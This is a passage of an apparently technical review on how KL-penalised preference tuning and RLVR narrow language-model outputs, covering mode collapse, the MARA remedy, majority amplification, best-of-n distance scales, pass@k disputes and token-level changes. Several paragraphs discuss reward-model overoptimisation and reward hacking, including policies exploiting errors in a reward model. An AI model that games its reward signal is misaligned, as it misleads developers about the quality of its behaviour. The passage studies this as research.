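Supporters of the local view see it as an advantage that responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the reference policy, but GX-Chen and colleagues see it as a second cause of collapse. If two correct answers earn the same reward and the reference policy gives one 99 times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are standard in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns a reward of 1. Preference tuning usually has graded rewards, so exact ties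 are rarer and reward differences have more influence on the odds.

For responses that differ in both respects, β decides how much reward it takes to make up for a low reference probability. The two are equally likely when

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with a vocabulary of 100 tokens. One good response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the policy should switch from favouring the first to favouring the second as β falls below 0.132. The trained policy matched this, favouring the first at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10. In the three-response example, C overtakes B at β = 0.91.

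Penalising forward KL looks like a natural remedy, because forward KL grows without limit as a model abandons the reference policy's responses. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has a different form,

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, this optimum gives C 94 per cent and A and B about 3 per cent each. That is much milder than the reverse-KL result, but C still dominates, and its share approaches 100 per cent as β falls. Equal rewards again leave the reference odds unchanged, because the denominators are the same.

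The milder form may still matter in practice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in RLVR on mathematics and SQL problems in *The Choice of Divergence*, and improved success rates over both single and many attempts. The example suggests a reason, since a response with a probability of 3 per cent will probably turn up within a few dozen attempts, whereas one with a probability of $10^{-8}$ will not.

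GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards instead. It sets a threshold for a good response and chooses as an anchor, $z$, the good response with the highest reference probability. Each good response $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second term exactly offsets the rarity of $y$ under the reference policy, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. If B and C both count as good in the example, B is the anchor and C's reward falls from 2 to 1.11. At β = 0.1, each gets almost exactly half the probability. The average original reward drops from 2.00 to 1.50, because MARA does not reward differences in quality above the threshold.

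The experiment closest to preference tuning started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, and trained it against a reward model on 10,000 user prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues then sampled ten responses to each of a separate set of prompts and scored them with a different reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related reinforcement learning method:

| Model | Reward on test prompts | Distinct answers in ten | Semantic diversity |
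|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with a forward-KL penalty had the highest reward and the most distinct answers, but neither version of MARA recovered the semantic diversity of the starting model. The two ordinary methods reduced the number of distinct answers by less than the standard errors of about 0.25. A near-total collapse would have left little more than one distinct answer in ten, so either β was high relative to the spread of rewards or training stopped well short of the optimum. The experiment is better evidence for MARA than for the claim that ordinary preference tuning reaches a collapsed target.

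In a drug-design task with a language model that writes molecules, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method with the same budget. However, MARA's molecules were less structurally varied by one measure.

### Collapse beyond the optimum

Another of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments produced a far more complete collapse, and the target alone does not explain it. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving the same number every time. In most of them that number was 1, which the starting model was already more likely to give. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

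Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target distribution keeps the starting model's odds between them. A run that produces only 1 has overshot that target unless the odds were already extreme, and a run that produces only 2 has shifted the odds in the wrong direction. Something in the training process must have removed the other number.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and an advantage $a_i$, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

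$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, training reinforces the more likely one more strongly, which makes it even more likely. Sampling noise can determine which outcome becomes more likely first, and this could explain any runs that settled on 2.

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. If some outcomes are worse, the advantages of the good ones shrink as the bad ones disappear, so the drift slows. The equation also describes reward maximisation without a KL penalty, which would pull the odds back towards the reference odds, though only weakly when β is small.

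*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers another explanation, in which the network cannot represent the target. With a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for the rest, the target approaches the "filtered model" as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the starting model with its invalid responses removed and the valid ones kept in their original proportions. It preserves all the variety among valid responses, and its reverse KL from the starting model is minus the log of the starting model's validity rate. But a network may be unable to reproduce those proportions exactly, while it can easily memorise one valid response. At small β, even a slight gain in validity outweighs closeness to the starting model, so training favours memorisation.

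Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences drawn from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy's third token can depend only on the second, so the policy cannot copy the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on only one of those three. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences that don't repeat one token throughout, and a policy with the same restriction could have come much closer to the filtered model.

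A transformer can attend to the first token, so it would not fail this test. Dymetman cites proofs that standard autoregressive models cannot represent some filtered models, but presents the claim that this leads to collapse in real training as a qualitative prediction.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reverse KL concentrates a model trained with RLVR on certain high-probability regions of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that this happens only when a model is too limited to match the target, and that a flexible model can match it under either forward or reverse KL. The disagreement is about whether a large language model, trained for a realistic number of steps, is flexible enough to do so. This question matters less for preference tuning, because graded rewards and a small β can make the target itself narrow.

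### Amplified majorities

People often disagree about which response is better, and the same exponential then works against the minority. Suppose a fraction $p$ of judges prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley–Terry model turns this split into a reward difference of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

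Slocum and colleagues prove this two-outcome result for both RLHF and DPO. If the reference policy is neutral and 80 per cent of judges prefer $y$, the odds of $y$ at β = 0.1 are $4^{10}$, about a million to one, so the optimal policy gives $y$ 99.9999 per cent of the time. It would match the judges' split only at β = 1. β has an absolute meaning here because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the reward.

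Slocum and colleagues extend the point to trivial choices, saying that the optimal policy would almost always pick the same one of two near-synonyms. Their formula doesn't quite support this at β = 0.1, where a 51–49 split becomes 60–40, but at β = 0.01 the same split becomes 98–2.

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, separates the two parts of the KL penalty. One part rewards varied output and the other rewards staying close to the reference policy, so a developer can increase the reward for variety alone. They compared the method with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but the new method beat it by 10 per cent on the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each. On multiple-choice questions, the DPO model's confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy than the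 supervised model's was. The two models differ only by the preference stage, so this is direct evidence that DPO sharpened the answer probabilities.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference policy's bias is a separate problem. If 70 per cent of people prefer apples to oranges and the reference policy already picks apples 80 per cent of the time, the target policy at β = 1 picks them 90 per cent of the time. This bias occurs even with a perfect reward model, and replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove it. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority view disappears.

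They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that applied only to responses resembling natural language. The tuned model's KL divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The improved models still did not closely match those preferences.

A related dispute concerns how well RLHF serves people on average. This is measured by distortion, the factor by which users' average satisfaction with the RLHF policy falls short of the best achievable average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) showed that distortion can grow exponentially with how consistently people choose the response they value more. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analysed RLHF with clipped rewards and traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the compared responses.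 When those responses come from the reference policy, distortion grows only linearly with people's consistency, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

This result contradicts the claim that RLHF must serve a divided population badly, but it doesn't show that RLHF represents minority views, since giving everyone the majority's favourite can produce high average satisfaction. The result also depends on a match that developers do not always maintain. For example, the "Think" models of Olmo 3 were trained on pairs written by other models, although they used DPO, which the analysis of clipped rewards does not directly cover.

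### From predictor to agent

An older form of the global view concerns what kind of system tuning produces. In 2022 posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer janus described base models as simulators of whatever text they are continuing, and contrasted them with tuned models that gave nearly the same answer every time, even when asked for a random number. janus first attributed this to RLHF. According to a later correction, the main model in question, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was tuned with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated samples, not RLHF.

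In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with chat models built on them. The chat models were worse at predicting the next token in every kind of text they tried, including assistant conversations, and further training on the same texts did not close the gap. The chat models were slightly less certain than the base models on human-written text but far more certain on their own output, where their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

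The chat models also reused long passages. Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that base and chat models had similar overall variety in their short phrases. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence appeared, on average, in 60 per cent of a chat model's responses to a prompt, almost twice the base model's rate. These shared passages often came in the same order, with more varied text between them. Li and colleagues interpret them as an implicit plan, and argue that any agent pursuing a goal has to make its future behaviour predictable.

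These comparisons span supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning, so they cannot show which stage produced the change. Predictable tokens are also weak evidence that a model plans ahead, because any model's upcoming tokens are easy to predict from its own internal states if its output distribution is narrow enough. One of the results favours the local view. The base model's internal states predicted the chat model's upcoming tokens better than the chat model's states predicted the base model's, as one would expect if the chat model's output were a subset of the base model's.

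The reward-tilted target also makes the line between predictor and agent less sharp. Let $V$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's possible completions of a partial response. The target's next-token distribution is then

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

A token gains probability if the text that follows it tends to earn a high reward. The optimal policy therefore chooses tokens for their consequences, as an agent does, but it is still exactly the reference policy's predictions reweighted by reward. Calling it an agent doesn't establish how far it has moved from the reference policy.

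### The local view's reply

Supporters of the local view can answer that the KL penalty rules out complete collapse. Korbak and colleagues attributed collapse to maximising reward without a penalty, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. But this guarantee has little practical value when β is small. In the example with β = 0.1, response A still has a probability of only about one in 80 million.

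A better answer is that training is meant to concentrate probability on good responses. If C really is the best response, the policy at β = 1 gives worse ones two thirds of the time. Sampling from the reference policy until C appears, which takes ten draws on average, would give almost exactly the β = 0.1 policy. That policy is narrow, but the reference policy could already produce everything in it. Amplifying majorities can also be useful when disagreement comes from careless judging. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that judges disagreed 37 per cent of the time in their own training data, and that much of this disagreement may have been noise.

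This answer has two limits. It applies only to the target distribution, so it does not cover runs that lose responses the target would have kept, as the random-number runs did. It also assumes that the reference policy produced the winning response often enough for someone to find it by sampling. Suppose C had a reference probability of one in a trillion, with A and B sharing the rest and the rewards unchanged. At β = 0.03, the target would still give C a probability of more than 99 per cent, at a reverse KL of about 27.6 nats. The formula would still be reweighting the reference policy, but users would see a response that no feasible amount of sampling from that policy would have produced. A training run that learns only from its own samples would probably never find C unless smaller improvements first made it more likely.

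## How far tuned models move, and whether they reach new responses

A distance of 10 nats means little without a comparison, and best-of-n sampling provides one. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Its distance from the reference policy has a simple formula, and it can only return responses that the reference policy generated.

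### Best-of-n as a scale for distance

Rank all responses to a prompt by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response beats. If ties are negligible, a response drawn from the reference policy has a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$ instead, so the KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log (n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

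The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ when $u$ is the largest of $n$ uniform draws between 0 and 1. The average of $u$ is $n/(n+1)$, which is the chance that the selected response beats a new one from the reference policy.

| n | KL (nats), at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
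| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula for best-of-n, long used as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-16 almost always returns 1, and its KL is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. As $n$ grows, the formula's value rises without limit, but the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$ and the win rate levels off at 75 per cent, because half the comparisons are ties.

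The formula fails when the same response turns up repeatedly among the $n$ draws. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 16$ and $\delta$ of one in 100,000, that is under 0.005 nats, so the formula is accurate for most long responses. For prompts with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", it is already loose at $n$ of about 20.

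Best-of-n also achieves its win rate with close to the smallest possible KL. When no single response is likely, best-of-16 has a KL of 1.835 nats, and the minimum for the same win rate is 1.833. A model can therefore beat its reference policy 94 per cent of the time, as judged by the reward model, by moving less than 2 nats. A tuned model that has moved 30 nats has gone much further than that win rate requires.

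### How reward grows with distance

The reward model is only a proxy for human preferences, and beyond some distance a higher proxy score no longer means better responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gains followed

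$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also drift in directions that do not affect the reward. A large KL after RLHF may therefore reflect the training method as much as the preferences. Some of the extra distance was useful, since reinforcement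 learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting policy but did not change the gold reward at that distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

Later work is mixed on whether a stronger penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. But in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. This improvement is consistent with Gao and colleagues' account, because a stronger penalty helps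 any run that would otherwise have gone past the peak. Stopping the run sooner might have helped just as much.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, and the runs that moved furthest often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

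The same β also produced different distances. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger ones, and IPO generally moved less than DPO.

The amount of preference data limits how much distance is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a law in which the gain in true reward grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The gain is then at most

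$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the square-root curve that the reward-tilted target follows when rewards are normally distributed. The second arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by roughly $s\sqrt{2\log N}$, so even choosing the best compared response gains only that much. If every response were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a budget of about 13 nats, and ten times as many would add only 2.3. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case where the gain is of the same order as the bound, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

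Their experiments tested the part of the law that concerns data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and they fitted proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to the labels. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they selected responses by best-of-n, or reweighted them as the reward-tilted target would, and recorded the highest true reward. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the fits were:

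| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The square-root-logarithmic form had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method. These results clearly rule out fast growth with data, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which fitted slightly better in two of the noisy settings. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, so their budget applies to an efficient method, and reinforcement learning may need many more nats for the same gain.

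### How far training runs go

Placing actual preference-tuning runs on this scale is difficult, because researchers usually plot KL over the course of training and seldom state a final value. The penalty does imply a ceiling. The reference policy has a KL of zero, so a tuned policy that scores at least as well on the penalised objective must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\text{gain in average reward}}{\beta}.$$

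Lambert gives 0.05 as the current β in open-instruct, a public training library. At that setting, a run that gained 2 units of reward could have moved as far as 40 nats. Best-of-n would need about $6 \times 10^{17}$ samples to move that far. An ordinary penalty therefore allows very large changes, though actual runs may not come near this limit.

Without a penalty, there is no such ceiling. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies without a penalty against two kinds of reward model, and both policies moved far from the reference policy. The one trained against an ordinary reward model performed poorly, while the one trained against a reward model adjusted to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses performed well. A long distance therefore indicates a risk that the policy has left the region where an ordinary reward model is accurate, but it is not by itself evidence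 of damage.

Two policies can match on both distance and reward and still write different responses. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF, on summarisation and dialogue. Starting from the same 1-billion-parameter supervised models, the two did about equally well on the penalised objective, but an LLM judge consistently preferred the responses of the new algorithm's policies.

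Most recent runs without a penalty use RLVR. *DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty because training a model to reason at length can take it far from its starting point. Lambert shows an OLMo 2 7B run that started from the base model with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, its reward rose, while its KL rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. Lambert also lists 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have no penalty towards a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so its developers removed it.

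Some restraint remains even without the penalty. Lambert cites work which found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find those closest to the starting model. Even the closest of these may be far away, so the finding sets no limit in nats on how far tuning moves the model.

### How much novelty a distance allows

A KL budget does limit how common a rare kind of response can become. Let $S$ be a set of responses to one prompt, such as all those that use a particular argument. Suppose the reference policy produces a response in $S$ with probability $q$ and the tuned model does so with probability $p$. Choosing a response is equivalent to first choosing whether it belongs to $S$ and then choosing which one it is. By the chain rule, the total KL is the KL of the first choice plus the average KL of the second. The second part cannot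 be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ \ge\ p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For $q = 10^{-6}$ and $p = 1/2$, the first term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 500{,}000 = 6.56$ and the second is $-0.35$. Raising a kind of response from one in a million to one half therefore takes at least 6.2 nats on that prompt. The minimum is enough only if the tuned model keeps the reference policy's proportions both inside and outside $S$. Other cases follow from the same formula:

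| Reference probability | Nats to reach 1% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.76 | 6.78 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 6.21 | 13.62 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 13.12 | 27.30 |

The bound prevents a nearby policy from usually giving a very rare response, but it does much less to stop that response from appearing at all. With a KL of only 0.08 nats, a one-in-a-million response can become 10,000 times as common, appearing about once in every hundred samples. Developers also tend to report KL averaged over prompts, and an average of 1 nat allows a KL of 6.2 nats on about one prompt in six.

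Which responses a policy makes more likely matters as much as how far it moves from the starting model. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so a kind of response that the starting model gives once in a million samples still appears less than once in 60,000. Another policy at the same distance from the starting model, 1.84 nats, could produce that kind of response 17 per cent of the time. A model can also move more than 100 nats and write nothing new, as in the earlier example of a model that always gives the same response. Distance alone therefore cannot show whether tuning reaches new responses, and testing this requires sampling the starting model many times and looking for those responses.

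### The dispute over pass@k

RLVR makes such a search practical because an automatic check can identify any correct answer. The evidence that follows is about RLVR, not preference tuning. Studies usually report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-s)^k$.

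Training can improve a model's results at $k = 1$ attempt but worsen them at large $k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

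Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with one attempt across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

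Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes in mathematics, since only the final answer is checked. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The same crossover appeared in programming problems, where guessing rarely produces code that passes every test.

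They also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Under the base model, the trained model's responses were also at least as predictable as most of the base model's own. The predictability comparison used only two problems, with 16 responses per model, and it averaged over tokens, so a long response can score as highly predictable and still contain a few tokens that the base model would almost never generate together.

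*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after RLVR. The original model solved all 29 within 64 random samples per problem. This result fits the local view, but GSM8K is easy for current models, and the original model solved these problems in 23.5 per cent of single attempts. The experiment does not show what happens on problems where the starting model almost never succeeds.

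The total number of problems solved can hide new solutions when a model learns to solve some problems during training but stops solving others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a growing number of previously solvable problems went unsolved. Chance explains some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, training updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

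Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, likewise found both gains and losses, with losses more common. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to primacy bias, a tendency of reinforcement learning to give too much weight to early experience. On either account, a model can learn to solve some new problems even when its pass@k falls. The fall shows that under ordinary RLVR, the problems a model can no longer solve outnumber the ones it learns to solve.

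Another reply is that typical runs stop too early to find new solutions, so the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project trained for longer. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a ProRLv2 model's performance levelled off after 3,000 steps and eventually declined with further training of the same kind. Sampling many more responses to each prompt restored progress, which suggests that the plateau came from too little exploration. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 to 32 responses per prompt, and found a slight improvement that still left the trained model behind the base model at large $k$. They left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model, so their results do not establish a limit on what the far bigger runs of 2026 can achieve.

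Part of the disagreement comes from the word "new". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts, and expansion as solving a problem outside that boundary. Under this definition, expansion is almost impossible if sampling allows every token, because the model gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. Claims about novelty therefore need to specify a finite number of attempts and a sampling method. Yue and colleagues' sampler excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so the models could not produce some responses that full sampling would have allowed.

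*Primitives and Paths* (2026) finds that whether tuning leads to new responses depends on what the starting model can already produce. In its synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning improved only checkpoints that already produced some successful solutions. Knowing every component skill was not enough if the model never combined them successfully. Some supervised training on combinations created the first successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. These results explain why experiments disagree, because RLVR can amplify occasional successes but gives no useful reward to a model that never succeeds. Whether a model succeeds at all depends on the number of attempts.

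### Sharpening compared with reward

A narrower version of the local view holds that reinforcement learning only sharpens the distribution, making responses the model already favours still more likely. Sharpening replaces each probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^\alpha$ for some $\alpha > 1$ and rescales. Unlike the reward tilt, it doesn't use the reward, so it helps only if the likely responses are also the good ones. In the earlier example, the three responses had reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the rarest had the highest reward. Sharpening with $\alpha = 2$ gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while the tilt at β = 1 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

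Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two within one training framework. One set of runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and another rewarded responses for being likely under the original model. They also tested two ways of sharpening without training: beam search, which looks for the most probable response, and power sampling, which approximates draws from the sharpened distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the percentages of problems solved in one attempt were:

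| Method | Math-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 23.0 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| RL for likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 25.2 |
| RL for likelihood, final checkpoint | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| RL for correct answers, final checkpoint | 66.9 | 27.2 |

On these easier benchmarks, sharpening without training did about as well as reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Training to maximise likelihood collapsed because each added token lowers a response's probability, which favours very short responses. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the response length, the final checkpoint still scored 60.0 per cent on Math-500.

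On harder problems from recent competitions, the two training-free methods did worse than ordinary sampling from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while reinforcement learning for correct answers did best. Reinforcement learning also improved pass@k over the starting model at various values of $k$, in contrast to the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. Task rewards therefore do more than sharpen the distribution. This result does not show that they create responses the starting model could not have given, because the reward tilt also makes unlikely correct answers more probable without adding new ones.

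### What carries over to preference tuning

The novelty bound applies unchanged to preference tuning, since it holds for any two distributions. Like RLVR, RLHF has difficulty reinforcing responses that the model never samples. But a reward model gives graded scores, so it can favour small steps towards a rare response even when a check for correct answers would score them all zero. RLHF might therefore reach some responses that RLVR would miss, including ones that exploit errors in the reward model.

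The size of the pass@k losses does not carry over to preference tuning, because Yue and colleagues trained their mathematics models directly from base models. Preference tuning normally follows supervised fine-tuning, and most of its prompts have no answer that a program can check. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO fell behind a method with more varied outputs on hard problems with 128 attempts. This also suggests a loss, but they compared two kinds of preference tuning.

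When DPO trains on another model's responses, as it did for Olmo 3's "Think" models, it resembles distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested, and concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns. DPO on another model's responses might also introduce responses that the reference policy would rarely produce, but only if training raises the absolute probability of those responses, which the DPO loss does not guarantee.

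## Which tokens change, and whether they account for the new behaviour

Researchers can find which tokens changed by comparing the next-token distributions of the tuned model and its reference policy at each position in a response. The total KL divergence between the two models does not show this. Most of these comparisons have found that the models agree closely at the large majority of positions and differ most near the start of the response. Other experiments swap tokens between the models to test how much of the new behaviour is due to the few positions where they differ substantially.

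### Comparing two models position by position

The tuned model writes a response to a prompt. A program then runs both the tuned model and the comparison model over the same prompt and response, and records each one's next-token distribution at every position. Researchers measure the difference between the two distributions as a KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, or as the rank that the comparison model gives to the tuned model's top token.

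Token probabilities can change a lot without changing the tokens' ranks. Suppose the reference policy gives its top token a probability of 0.40, and the tuned model gives the same token 0.95 and leaves the other tokens in their original proportions. The KL at that position is 0.70 nats. Twenty such positions would add up to 14 nats without changing any top-ranked token.

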